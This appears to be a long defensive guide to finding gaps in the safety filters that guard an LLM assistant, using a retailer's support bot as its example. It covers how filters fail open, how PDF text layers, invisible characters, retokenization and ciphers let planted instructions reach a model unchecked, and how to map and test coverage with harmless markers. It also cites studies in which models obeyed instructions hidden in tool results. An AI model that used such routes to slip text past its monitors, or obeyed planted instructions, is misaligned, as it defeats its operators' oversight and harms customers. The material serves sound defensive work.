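Model Armor fails closed behind LiteLLM but open in Google's own Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that the platform skips the check and continues if Model Armor is unreachable, has an error, or isn't available in the region. This integration also doesn't check documents. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* points out that an ordinary answer from the model therefore doesn't prove that screening took place, and it recommends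 logging skipped and failed checks separately from clean ones.

The meaning of "fail open" varies. In LangChain's Model Armor component, `fail_open` lets prompts through even after the filter has judged them unsafe. A developer who turns it on to keep an application running during filter outages would turn off blocking altogether.

### Availability against security

The case for failing open is that a filter outage shouldn't take down the whole product. Suppose a filter is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month. If the assistant fails closed, customers lose it for those 43 minutes on top of any outages of the model itself. The effect is larger for agents, which run many checks per task. If a task runs twenty checks, each with an independent 0.1% chance of failing, about 2% of tasks will stop unnecessarily. Retrying would let most of them finish if the failures were independent,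 but it does little during a long outage.

By comparison, failing open seems to weaken security very little, at least if failures happen at random. In the earlier formula, c for a fully covered channel falls from 1 to 0.999. A filter that catches 95% of the hostile text it reads would then catch 94.9% of all that arrives, and hardly anyone would accept an extra 43 minutes of downtime to recover a tenth of a percentage point.

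But outsiders can influence some failures. Whoever writes a document decides how long it is, and if a check always fails on long documents, c is zero for those documents, however reliable the service is on average. The small loss when failures are random therefore does not predict the loss under attack.

Outsiders can also exploit a filter that fails closed. A seller who can attach files to an order could attach one too large for the filter and stop the assistant from answering any question about that order. A shop's staff can sort this out by hand, but in a service that people rely on in an emergency, refusing to answer can do more harm than most of what the filter is meant to catch.

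Whether a filter should fail open depends on the cause of the failure, so a single default is too crude. Failing open makes most sense for short outages that outsiders can't trigger. It makes little sense for text that is too long or a file that the filter can't open, since the same input will fail every time. It makes least sense for configuration errors, which can leave a filter off for months. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS*, on a filter from Palo Alto Networks, draws part of this distinction. Operators can let requests through when the service is down, but configuration errors always block requests. Google's agent platform also reports permission and quota errors when the operator has set it to block.

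The right choice also depends on what the model can do with unchecked text. While the filter is down, the retailer could disable the refund tool but let its assistant keep using the help pages to answer questions.

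## When the filter and the model receive different versions of the same content

A filter can check the right channel at the right step, finish on time, and still inspect different content from what the model reads. This happens when software converts the content separately for each. Suppose a customer uploads a PDF invoice to the retailer's support assistant. The retailer's code extracts the text for the filter but sends the original file to the model provider, which extracts the text with a different program. The filter's log shows that it checked the invoice, but there is still a coverage gap if the two programs produced different text.

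### From a file or page to text

A PDF contains instructions for drawing a page and separate information for extracting its text, which search functions and screen readers need. The PDF standard doesn't require the two to agree. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) identifies 25 ways they can differ. Some involve text that doesn't show on the page. In others, no text is hidden, but the extractor returns different words from the ones displayed, or the same words in a different order. For example, if a returns form lists items in one column and decisions in the next, an extractor that reads down each column separates every item from its decision.

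Liu and Ming ran a test file for each difference through 16 PDF programs. Adobe Acrobat extracted text that did not match the page in 9 of the 25 cases, and Pdfium, an open-source library, did so in 22. They then sent test documents to seven commercial AI services and counted a case if the model relied on the extracted version in at least one of ten trials. The services' totals ranged from 12 to 21 cases. When Liu and Ming removed the differences from the documents, none of 1,260 runs produced the false answer.

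The same model gave different totals depending on how the file reached it:

| Model | Maker's own API | Another company's cloud | Web chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 17 (Azure) | 19 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) | 19 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | Not tested | 0 on short files, 21 at 120 pages |

These models date from March 2026 and have since been replaced, so the totals may be out of date. But three Anthropic models of very different ability had identical results, which suggests that the file-processing software matters more than the model. A retailer that moves its assistant to another cloud could therefore change what the model reads, even if the model and the filter stay the same.

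Liu and Ming didn't pair a safety filter with a model, but their totals suggest how often the two could read different text. LlamaParse, a document-conversion tool, returned the altered or hidden text in 10 cases, and GPT-5.4 relied on it in 21. If a retailer used LlamaParse to prepare the filter's copy and sent the original to GPT-5.4, the model could read text missing from the filter's copy in at least 11 cases. Extracting the text once and sending it to both the filter and the model would remove that mismatch, although the text could still differ from the displayed page.

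### Reviewing the displayed page

Staff who check a document by looking at it may miss text that the model reads. Two small demonstrations from autumn 2026 tested this with a web page and a PDF.

Saxton's *Hidden prompts in web content* (2026) describes a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants. The text extractor dropped two, one from a comment in the page's code and one from an image description. The other four reached the model as ordinary text. The page's styling concealed three of those, and the fourth was a visible note, although Saxton calls all six hidden.

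The displayed page showed only one of the four instructions that the model received, while the page's code contained all four and two more that the model never received. Only the extracted text matched the model's input, and text from a different extractor might not match, since it might include image descriptions.

Saxton asked about the bins in three ways, including through an agent that could run commands and write files. Each time the model gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted and obeyed none of them. The test covered one page on one home system, so it is weak evidence of how often models would obey such text. Saxton doesn't rely on the refusals, and blocks an agent from writing, sending or running anything once it has read a web page.

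In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, two versions of an algebra quiz. The printed pages looked the same, with five problems and an optional challenge, but the second version had a sixth problem hidden in the PDF's text layer. Both assistants solved a sixth problem only when the file contained one, and both remarked that it was missing from the visible quiz. They didn't visibly comply with other hidden requests, such as one to identify themselves.

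A teacher who had approved the printed quiz would not have known about the extra question. An attack filter might have missed it even in the extracted text, because this sixth problem was an ordinary quadratic equation. Someone would have had to compare the extracted text with the page to find it. An extra item on a receipt could also affect a refund without looking like an attack. Howard ran each assistant once on each version and couldn't control how the assistants processed the PDF, so the four answer sheets show that this can happen but not how often.

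### Clues that disappear during extraction

Extraction can also remove the evidence that text was hidden. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with concealed instructions. They gave the extracted text to Prompt Guard, Meta's small classifier, which caught 25% of the concealed instructions in the test set. They also trained a detector on both the text and the structure of the file, such as where and how it draws each piece of text. This detector caught 971 of 973 and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files, or 4%.

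Prompt Guard received the hostile words, so its misses were detection failures. The comparison doesn't show how much the file's structure contributed, because the new detector was trained on this collection and Prompt Guard wasn't. Models trained on structure alone did much worse, with F1 scores of at most 65%, compared with 96% for the combined detector. A model trained on text alone scored perfectly, but partly by recognising marker words that the researchers had put in the files. The combined detector did worse than chance at ranking one kind of concealed message that was missing from its training data. The collection contains no real business documents.

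A service can avoid much of the problem by giving the model an image of each page, so the model gets what a person would see. Gemini's web chat appeared to do this for files up to 80 pages long. At 120 pages it behaved as if it had switched to extracted text, and the model relied on that text in 21 of the 25 cases. The chat gave users no notice of the change. A team that tests only short files would miss such a switch.

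Comparing every page with its text is slow. Liu and Ming report that drawing the pages and reading them with optical character recognition (OCR) took over 20 seconds per PDF. Their own scanner, which looks for suspicious structures in the file, averaged under 0.3 seconds on academic papers. But it raised a high-confidence warning about fonts on 6.8% of those papers, and all 30 warnings they checked by hand were harmless. They recommend using the scanner to choose which files need a closer comparison, since blocking every flagged file would stop many ordinary papers.

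### Normalized and invisible characters

Two pieces of extracted text can look identical and still differ. Unicode, the standard for storing characters as numbers, often has more than one way to represent the same thing. For example, the letter é can be a single character, or an e followed by a separate accent. Converting such variants to a standard form is called normalization. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of tokenizers, describes some that leave the text alone, some that join or separate accents, and some that also replace characters with similar-looking standard ones, which can lose information.

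Text can also contain invisible characters, often for good reasons. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes software for cleaning up scanned text, explains that Unicode provides a zero-width space to mark possible line breaks in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which have no visible spaces between words. Deleting every invisible character would therefore damage some legitimate text.

Changing the text for only the filter or only the model creates a risk. If a filter removes invisible characters before its check but the application sends the original text to the model, the model receives characters that the filter didn't check. If the application removes them after the check, a word that they split during the check may be whole when it reaches the model. The filter and the model could also differ in how they handle the JSON escaping that Microsoft requires for documents.

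*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) recommends treating decoded or transformed content as untrusted until a component has classified it again, and attaching a record of where each piece of text came from. In the support assistant, the retailer could follow this advice by normalizing text before the check and sending the model the version that passed. The software should keep the original for comparison and record which characters it removed and where. Hundreds of invisible characters in an English review would deserve a closer look, but they might be normal in a Thai one.

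A more heavily simplified copy of the text could also help a word filter find disguised spellings. *Institutional Books* describes one version that preserves the visible text and a second, much less detailed version that the software uses only to recognise duplicate passages. A filter that uses a simplified copy should also check the version the model will read.

Schwarz's diagnosis has stronger evidence than the proposed remedy. In August and September 2025, Schwarz tested 41 failure patterns, mostly on commercial models, and found that systems often passed on interpreted content without checking it again. The proposed defence, a design called Countermind, had not yet been tested.

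### Different tokens from the same characters

A filter and a model can receive the same text as different tokens, because they often have different tokenizers. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compared the tokenizers of two safety classifiers on 100 random sequences. One produced about 1.73 times as many tokens as the other, so a 20-token sequence became about 35 tokens. The difference would probably be smaller for ordinary prose, because most tokenizers have single tokens for common words.

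An application may need to split text into pieces that fit a filter's inspection window. If it counts tokens with a tokenizer other than the filter's, a piece that it measures at 512 tokens could be about 885 tokens for the filter, which might then cut off the end or reject the piece. To avoid this, the application should measure and split text with the filter's own tokenizer, and engineers should update the tokenizer and the filter together.

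A missing tokenizer can be harder to notice than a mismatched one. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a clinical language model whose tokenizer was missing. The loading software raised no error and substituted a vocabulary of only five tokens. The model then gave a default answer to text it couldn't read, with normal-looking probabilities. The researchers noticed only because the results contradicted an earlier measurement. They recommend checking the vocabulary size at start-up, and also how much of a fixed test sentence the tokenizer fails to recognise. A safety filter needs the same check, because without a working tokenizer it could approve or reject everything regardless of content.

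Even a single tokenizer's vocabulary usually allows many ways to split a text. The word "refund" might be one token or two, "ref" and "und". The tokenizer normally chooses a standard split, and the model's training data contains only standard splits. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) studies what happens when a model receives the same text split differently.

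Wolf and colleagues found that models could often still understand text split into tokens in non-standard ways, but refused harmful requests less reliably. For OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, an automated search found splits that produced unsafe answers to 40% of 200 harmful requests without changing any characters in the text. They also trained a probe to recognise harmful requests from the model's internal activations. It identified all of them with the standard split, 60% with random splits, and 32% with the splits the search found.

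The probe results are relevant to Khatri and colleagues' detector, which also uses a model's activations instead of a separate copy of the text. This avoids differences between two copies, but the detector may still fail on inputs unlike its training examples. The 32% figure doesn't apply directly to this detector because the two studies tested different probes and models.

Wolf and colleagues then trained the model to respond to unusual splits the way it responded to standard ones. This cut the attack's success rate from 40% to between 2% and 4%. The model lost some accuracy on general benchmarks but refused harmless requests at close to its earlier rate. Training on harmless prompts alone reduced the success rate only to 31.5%, so the examples had to include harmful requests. The main tests used three small open models and measured their own refusals. The training might also help a separate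 filter, but that would need its own test.

A customer who types into the support assistant can't choose how the text is split into tokens, because the tokenizer does that. The risk is greater in software that accepts token numbers directly. There, a text log wouldn't fully record the model's input, so the operator would need to log the tokens too.

### Text in a code or cipher

Sometimes the filter and the model receive the same characters but only the model can interpret them, which is a detection failure. Large models can often read text in a simple cipher or a standard encoding, while a smaller filter may not. Google Cloud states that Model Armor doesn't decode encoded content.

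*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes a way to recognise encoded text with little computation. Tokenizers have long tokens for common words but have to build encoded text from short ones. The method divides the number of characters by the number of tokens and flags the text if the result is below a threshold, which is 2.92 for GPT-4o's tokenizer. In the paper's example, that tokenizer splits a 613-character English passage into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. The same passage in a simple cipher takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token, so the method flags only the ciphered version.

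Zychlinski and Kainan tested about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each, with four tokenizers. Overall accuracy was between 99.7% and 99.9%, which is probably too optimistic for live traffic. They appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts they tested on. Encoded text also made up about 84% of the collection, so flagging everything would have scored about 84%. In a shop's chat, where nearly all messages are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than real detections.

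Chinese and Arabic text normally has fewer characters per token than English, so the basic method can wrongly flag it as encoded. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest recognising these languages with a second tokenizer, from the older model GPT-2. They didn't study encoded messages in these languages.

Mixed text is also difficult, because a short encoded passage barely changes the average of a long plain one. If the support assistant's 17,240-token prompt averaged 4.8 characters per token, replacing 100 tokens with encoded text that averages 2.1 would lower the overall average only to about 4.78. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore also describe a sliding window that examines a few tokens at a time, five in their example, but they don't report an accuracy rate for it. Such a window could well flag tracking numbers and product codes in an order record.

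The method detects that text is encoded but doesn't determine what it means. A retailer that blocked every match would also block some harmless content. If the retailer decoded the text instead, Schwarz's rule would require it to run the decoded text through the safety filter before the model received it.

### Images and speech

Models and filters receive images and sound in different forms. A text filter may receive only the words that OCR finds in a picture, while the model processes the picture itself. If a customer photographs the label on a broken kettle, OCR might miss small print that the model can read. Schwarz warns that developers often treat OCR and speech recognition output as neutral, although an outsider may have supplied the words.

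An image filter can also receive an altered copy. Model Armor accepts only JPEG, PNG and BMP images and limits file size, so an application might have to convert or shrink a customer's photo for the filter. If it sends the original to the model, the model may be able to read fine print that the filter can't. The application should send the converted image to both, or at least test whether small text stays legible after conversion.

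LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes a filter that checks a transcript of live speech. A voice model that processes the audio directly could interpret a word differently from the transcription software, and the filter checks only the transcribed version. So far, only LiteLLM's own content filter supports this kind of check, so a company can't assume that the third-party filter it uses for text chat will also work for voice.

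In sessions that only produce a transcript, however, LiteLLM forwards the transcript even if the filter flags something, and then sends an error message. An application that passes each transcript to a chat model would therefore have to wait for the filter's result first.

### Formats outside the filter's scope

Some filters don't check certain formats. Microsoft says its Foundry guardrails apply to all models sold by Azure, except prompts and responses processed by "audio models such as Whisper", which converts speech to text. If the retailer used Whisper to transcribe a phone message and sent the transcript to a chat model, the chat model's guardrail should be able to check the words.

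A voice assistant that answers directly may have no such second check. Microsoft's page on default safety policies excludes only Whisper models, which suggests that other audio models are covered. But an older page, *Audio capabilities in Azure OpenAI in Azure AI Foundry Models*, has the broader exclusion. It also lists models for live conversation and recommends them for customer support. A company should assume that the guardrail doesn't check its voice assistant until it has tested this.

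Google's coverage of documents depends on how a company connects to Model Armor. Google Cloud lists these differences:

| Connection | Content that Model Armor can check |
|---|---|
| Direct calls to Model Armor's API | Text, documents and images |
| Gemini Enterprise | Text and documents, but not images inside documents |
| Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Text |
| Agent Gateway, Apigee, Service Extensions and Google's MCP servers | Text |

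Gemini Enterprise and the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform have similar names, so it is easy to assume that Model Armor covers the same content in both. In Gemini Enterprise, it screens documents that users add to a request, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise*. On the Agent Platform, Google Cloud doesn't support checking "prompts and responses that contain documents or file uploads". It is unclear from this wording whether Model Armor still checks the typed part of such a prompt. If it doesn't, attaching any PDF would also leave the customer's question unchecked.

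Google advises developers on that platform to send documents directly to Model Armor's API. Model Armor would then extract the document's text independently of the Gemini model. Liu and Ming's results suggest that even if Model Armor finds no problem in a PDF, Gemini may read different words from the same file.

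## How to specify everything the model can read

Before a company can tell which text its filters miss, it needs an input-surface specification, which is a list of every channel through which text can reach its model. Each entry names the people who can write to the channel and the filters that check it. A spreadsheet is enough for a system the size of the retailer's support assistant.

### Working back from the rendered prompt

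The model API's documentation lists every field a request can contain, but the model can also read text that other software adds after the application sends the request. This text includes Anthropic's formatting instructions for tools and the results of hosted web searches.

Some services store the conversation themselves and add it to the model's input, so the application sends only an identifier and the newest message. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for logging what software does, gives OpenAI's Assistant threads and AWS's Bedrock agent sessions as examples. A team that listed the model's inputs from the request fields alone would miss the stored conversation.

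It is safer to start from the rendered prompt and work back to its sources. A team that runs its own model can save this text just before the tokenizer converts it, then write down where each part came from. If nobody can explain a part, the team has found a channel it didn't know about.

Providers of hosted models usually don't return the rendered prompt, so the team has to log the outgoing request and compare its token count with the provider's. OpenTelemetry has a field for the provider's count, which should include cached tokens and use the provider's own total if there is one. Suppose the retailer counts 17,240 tokens in its request, but the provider reports 17,900. Some of the 660 extra tokens are chat template markers. If the retailer repeats the request without tools and the difference falls to 150, about 510 tokens probably came from text that the provider adds when tools are present.

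This comparison shows how much text is missing, but not what that text is. It also requires the model's own tokenizer, and it can miss text that the provider leaves out of the total, possibly including the unbilled tokens that AWS may add to some requests.

No single prompt contains every channel, so the team should also save prompts from a very long conversation, a request with an attachment, a handoff between agents and a failed tool call. Error messages are easy to overlook and can repeat text that an outsider supplied.

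### Tracing text to its writers

The team should trace each part of the prompt back to a person or an organisation. For the support assistant's order record, tracing the text to the order database is not enough, because a courier may have typed the delivery note. A team that stopped there would probably mark the whole record as internal.

Text from one source may need several entries if different people can write different parts of it. For example, the same search returns customer reviews and help articles, but only staff can edit the articles. Likewise, a customer's display name needs its own entry if the application inserts it into the system prompt.

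A team can use existing lists of fields to check its specification for omissions. Grafana lists the fields from which it can remove sensitive text before storing a record of a model call. They include system prompts, message text, tool descriptions, tool results, the model's "thinking blocks", error messages and the data that a workflow passes between steps. A team writing its first specification could easily forget the last three. But Grafana's list leaves out images and other media, so a team that copied it would miss the customer's photo of a broken kettle. The stored records are also a poor substitute for the prompt, because Grafana may have removed words that the model read.

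AWS's *Concepts* describes InvokeGuardrailChecks, a call that runs checks on whatever messages an application sends. Each message has a role and up to ten blocks of text, and both messages and blocks are numbered. A specification can use these numbers to record where each piece of text is, for example that the help pages are in the second block of the last message.

The format accepts only text and has only three roles (system, user and assistant). To check an order record, the retailer has to convert it to text and assign it one of those roles. The role is the only information the filter receives about the record's origin. The specification should record that role and name the checks, because AWS runs only the checks that the request includes. If a request includes only the sensitive-information check, the filter receives the order record but doesn't look for planted instructions.

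### What each entry should contain

The table has two entries from the retailer's specification, with invented details. The retailer uses Amazon's guardrail through guardrailConfig and hasn't marked any text.

| | Help pages and reviews | Order record |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write to it | Help-page staff, and customers through reviews | Retail staff, and sellers and couriers through the delivery note |
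| When it enters | After the search, before the first model call | After the order lookup, before the second model call |
| How software converts it | From web page to plain text, then into passages in the user's message | From database fields to JSON, then into a tool-result block |
| Maximum length | Nine passages of 500 tokens | None, because the delivery note has no limit |
| Which filter reads it, and in what form | Bedrock guardrail, as plain text, with harm and attack checks | None |
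| What happens if the check fails | Unknown until tested | No check runs |
| Versions | Application 4.2, guardrail version 7 | Application 4.2, guardrail version 7, order-lookup tool 1.9 |

The maximum length matters more than the typical length. The support assistant's order record usually has about 3,000 tokens, which would fit in many filters' inspection windows, but a seller could make it much longer. The retailer needs to know the record's maximum length before choosing a filter for it.

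The row for the filter should identify the exact text the filter receives. In Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a developer does this with a path such as `$.tool_call.args`, which means the arguments of the current tool call. An entry that said only "checks tool calls" would leave open whether the filter also receives the tool's name or the conversation that led to the call. Microsoft points out that classifiers often receive isolated text with no indication of which tool is about to run.

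Version numbers are necessary because the same product can check different text after an upgrade. They also help interpret logs. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, OpenTelemetry added tool definitions in version 1.38 and a record for document searches in version 1.40. If a log contains no tool definitions, the assistant may have no tools, or its logging library may be too old to record them.

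### The support assistant's coverage matrix

A coverage matrix puts all the entries side by side. The retailer's first filter, on the chat box, runs once, when a question arrives. The retailer later added the Bedrock guardrail, which runs before every model call. As before, the help pages arrive as text and the history contains only text.

| Channel | Tokens | Can outsiders write to it? | Chat-box filter | Bedrock guardrail |
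|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 1,200 | No | Not read | Not read |
| Tool definitions | 2,500 | Only suppliers of outside tools | Not read | Not read |
| Conversation history | 6,000 | Only if an earlier turn quoted them | Not read again | Read |
| User's message | 40 | Only if the customer pastes in their text | Read | Read |
| Retrieved documents | 4,500 | Yes, through reviews | Not read | Read |
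| Tool result | 3,000 | Yes, through the delivery note | Not read | Not read |
| Text added by the provider | Unknown | Unknown | Not read | Unknown |
| Known total | 17,240 | 7,500 in the two "yes" rows | 40 | 10,540 |

Outsiders can write to channels that supply 7,500 of the 17,240 tokens, or 43.5%, and the chat-box filter reads none of those 7,500. The guardrail reads the 4,500 tokens of retrieved documents, but neither check reads the other 3,000, which come from the order record.

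Staff wrote most of the help pages and most fields of an order record, so outsiders wrote only some of the 7,500 tokens. The figure would fall if the retailer gave reviews and delivery notes their own entries. It could also rise if an earlier turn quoted a courier's email or a supplier wrote some of the tool definitions. Even a low figure would leave room for a planted instruction, which may need only a sentence.

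The matrix describes one moment in one conversation. The guardrail also reads the model's reply, but the reply has no row because it isn't part of the prompt until the next turn, when it becomes conversation history. The order record may also stay in the history, still as a tool result, and the guardrail would skip it again on every later call.

A finished matrix is useful to attackers too. Meiri (2026) writes in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* that attackers increasingly map tool formats and the limits of guardrails before they attack. The retailer should restrict access to the matrix and especially keep it out of the help pages that the assistant searches.

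### Ranking the gaps

Few companies can close every gap at once. The order in which they close them should depend mainly on who can write to each channel and what the model can do after reading it. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, treats both as major risks. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP's 2026 list ranks prompt injection first and "excessive agency", roughly the danger of giving a model too much power to act, third.

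With both filters running, the order record is the retailer's most urgent gap. Any seller or courier can write to it, and the model still has access to the refund tool when it reads the record. The gap would be less serious if the assistant could only answer questions.

The tool definitions probably come next. Fewer people can change them, but the model reads them in every conversation, so one altered description could affect every customer. If the retailer connects to a remote tool server run by a company it hardly knows, the tool definitions could rank above the order record. The fixed system prompt comes last because only the retailer's developers write it.

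How long the text lasts also matters. Invicti, a security company, warns that an instruction planted in a model's memory or a document store can affect every later conversation that reads from it. A delivery note normally affects questions about one order. But if the retailer later lets the assistant save notes about customers, the assistant could copy an instruction from the delivery note into them, where it could affect conversations months later. The gap would then be more serious even though the delivery note hadn't changed.

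### What published standards record

The retailer could record some of this information in standard formats, using OpenTelemetry's format for individual model calls and a bill of materials (a parts list for software) for the system as a whole.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. Companies that follow it describe how data flows from each source to its destination, which external services the system uses, its tokenizer and its maximum context length. They also list input and output filters, in a separate group of security controls, but they don't have to state which data each filter reads. The retailer could therefore truthfully list a prompt injection filter without disclosing that it reads only 40 of 17,240 tokens.

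The Agent Control Standard, now part of OWASP's GenAI Security Project, has a bill of materials for agents. It is separate from Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, also abbreviated ACS. The table compares the proposed text of its version 0.1.0 with the other two formats.

| Information | OpenTelemetry's model-call record | Agent Control Standard's parts list | G7 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Optional | No entry | No separate entry |
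| Tool definitions | Optional | Name, version, supplier and capability, but not the description | Tools listed as software |
| Retrieved documents | Optional, as part of the messages | Name and type of each source | Covered by data flow |
| Who can write the text | Only the role of each message | Who registered each component | Source of each data flow |
| Which filter reads it | No field | No entry | Filters listed separately |

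OpenTelemetry comes closest to recording what the model reads, but the fields that hold text are off by default. Logging software may also shorten the text, so a log that looks complete can lack the end of a long document. OpenTelemetry's separate record for document searches may not help, because the example it gives contains document identifiers and relevance scores but not the text. TrueFoundry (2026) reported in August that OpenTelemetry still marked its AI conventions as in development and had made no official release from their new repository.

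OpenTelemetry's model-call record has no field for filters. According to a proposal to OpenTelemetry, vendors have no agreed way to record which detection rule matched or what the enforcing software did. A Microsoft library partly fills this gap. It creates a separate record each time a guardrail runs, links it to the model call or tool call the guardrail protects, and can store the text the guardrail received. Storing that text is optional too, and it creates another copy of customers' private data. But with both records, a team could compare the guardrail's input with the model's.

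The Agent Control Standard also defines sixteen points, called hooks, where a separate program can inspect or stop an agent's actions. Only six are required, and they include user messages and tool results but not document searches or memory. An agent could therefore meet the standard without providing a hook to check the 4,500 tokens of help pages when they arrive. An optional part of the standard records where each piece of data came from and what other data it was derived from. Of these formats, it comes closest to recording who wrote the text.

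Other guidance is less specific. OWASP (2026) describes its top ten as a guide to risks, with attack scenarios and ways to reduce the risks. It can help a team find channels but doesn't provide a format for listing them. NIST, the US standards agency, is adapting its general catalogue of security controls for AI. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* lists planned versions for generative AI and for single-agent and multi-agent systems. In February 2026, NIST was still collecting comments on an outline for predictive AI. The publications page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists a finished taxonomy of attacks but no finished set of controls.

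None of these formats has a place for the whole entry, so the practical choice is to keep the coverage matrix as a separate document and link to it from the bill of materials. The G7 list allows this, since its data-flow element can be a link.

### When to reopen the specification

A specification goes out of date quickly. OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM*, written when the Agent Control Standard was still called the Agent Observability Standard, requires an update when a model, tool, tool server, knowledge source, memory store or agent appears, disappears or changes its capabilities. These are sensible triggers, but they only cover components of the agent. The retailer should also reopen its specification after:

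- an upgrade to a gateway, filter or software kit, since defaults can change, as agentgateway's did for tool results
- a new endpoint or a move to another cloud, where the filter may not run or the provider may convert files differently
- a change in how the application sends text, such as turning the help-page search into a tool
- a change in who can write to a channel, such as adding reviews to the help-page search
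- a new action for the model, such as issuing larger refunds, which changes the ranking even if coverage stays the same

Software can detect some of these changes. The retailer could store a hash of the specified tool definitions and block any release whose definitions don't match it. For remote tool servers, the assistant should make this comparison whenever it loads the definitions, because a supplier can change them between the retailer's releases.

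A bill of materials might not reveal that a supplier has rewritten a tool's description, which the model reads. The earlier OWASP version included each tool's description, but the proposed version 0.1.0 lists no required or optional field for it, so every listed field could stay the same after the rewrite. The basic inventory also records components only at the start of a session, and companies have to adopt an optional extension to report later changes.

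Changes to who can write to a source are harder to detect, because they often start outside the AI team. The staff who add reviews to the help site may not know that an assistant searches it, so the people responsible for each source need to know that a model reads it. A fixed review date also helps, because hosted services can change without a new version number on the retailer's side.

### What only the provider can disclose

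A team can't complete the row for text that the provider adds, because only the provider knows the exact wording. The provider also controls how its servers turn a PDF or photo into model input, whether they shorten a long conversation, what a memory feature inserts, and whether any filter reads the results of hosted tools. The team can learn some of this by experiment, but its findings may be outdated after the provider's next update.

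Providers have some reason to keep the wording private. OWASP's 2026 list includes "hidden context exposure", which covers leaks of system prompts and tool formats. But the retailer doesn't need the wording if the provider says whether anyone outside the provider can write to the added text, roughly how long it is, which filters read it, and how much notice customers will get before it changes. An attacker would learn much less from these answers than from the text itself.

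Until the provider answers, the retailer should write "unknown" in those cells. A colleague could easily read an empty cell as "no text enters here", but one who sees "unknown" knows what to ask before connecting the next tool.

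## Testing what the filter received

The retailer's specification relies largely on vendors' documentation, which can be out of date or, like AWS's account of system prompts, contradictory. The retailer can check the documentation by putting harmless text in each channel and recording whether the filter and the model each receive it.

### Why high scores don't show coverage

A filter's benchmark score estimates only d in the earlier formula, the share of received attacks that the filter catches. It doesn't measure coverage, because testers give every text directly to the filter.

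Attacking the whole assistant doesn't show how much of the model's input the filter inspects, since the model may ignore an instruction that no filter has read. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) planted instructions containing unique strings, and recorded separately whether each string was still visible to the model and whether the model obeyed. With no defence in place, the two models tested obeyed none of 16 instructions in documents but 15 of 16 in tool results, although all 32 strings were visible. A team that tested only documents might have wrongly concluded that a filter had blocked the instructions.

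The models had 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, so these rates are a poor guide to current assistants. But coverage gaps are harder to find this way with a better model, because it follows fewer of the instructions that get past the filter.

### The marker test

A marker test measures coverage without attacking anything:

1. Create a different harmless string, or marker, for each channel.
2. Add a rule to the filter that flags every marker, and set the filter to record matches without blocking.
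3. Put each marker into its channel by the route that real text takes.
4. Send a request, and save both the text the filter received and the rendered prompt.
5. Look for each marker in both records and classify the result.

| Did the filter receive it? | Did the model receive it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Read |
| No | Yes | Missed (a coverage gap) |
| Yes | No | Blocked by the filter, or removed after the check |
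| No | No | Blocked earlier, or never in the channel |

A marker counts as inspected only if the filter finished checking it before the model received it, so the tester also needs the times of both events. If neither record contains a marker, the tester has to find out why. Another component may have blocked it, or the help-page search may not have returned the review that contained it.

*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) uses similar strings to detect when a model leaks retrieved documents. These strings have no meaning and don't occur in ordinary text, which also makes them suitable for a marker test. Plain letters and digits are safest, because software that normalizes text is unlikely to change them. A sensitive-information filter may mask a marker that looks like a phone number or password.

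Software can shorten or convert text on its way through the system, so a tester who wants to mark the delivery note should type the marker into the courier's form rather than write it directly into the order database.

If the filter blocks the first marker it finds, the model never runs and calls no tools, so there are no tool results to test. With products that have no record-only mode, such as Microsoft Foundry's guardrails for agents, the tester has to use one marker per run.

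A word filter is usually the easiest rule to add, but it may not read the same text as the check the retailer relies on. In AWS's guardrail, for instance, a word filter may read unmarked text that other checks skip, so testing with one could make the attack detector's coverage look better than it is. It is safer to test each check with something harmless that triggers it. For a topic filter, the retailer could copy AWS's example and forbid heavy metal, then put a sentence about heavy metal in every channel.

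### Recording what each received

A flag proves that the filter received the marker, but a missing flag may only mean that the new rule didn't load. A record of the text the filter received is therefore better evidence, and some products keep one. Google Cloud's *Configure logging* describes a Model Armor setting that logs each prompt and response with the filter's results. The application can attach its own ID to a request, so a tester can match the filter's log entry to the application's. Google Cloud's *Correlate Model Armor logs with Gemini Enterprise logs* covers how to match entries for a product that screens text at several points.

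OpenAI's *Types* lists `checked_text` as an optional field in results from the company's Guardrails library. An earlier copy of the same reference, *types python*, listed it as required. An upgrade could therefore remove the field from some results, and a test script should report "unknown" instead of "missed" when the field is missing. A separate field shows whether the check failed to run.

Testers should use invented customer data, because records of what the filter received can expose private information. AWS warns that its guardrail trace contains unmasked names and email addresses even when the guardrail has masked them in the reply.

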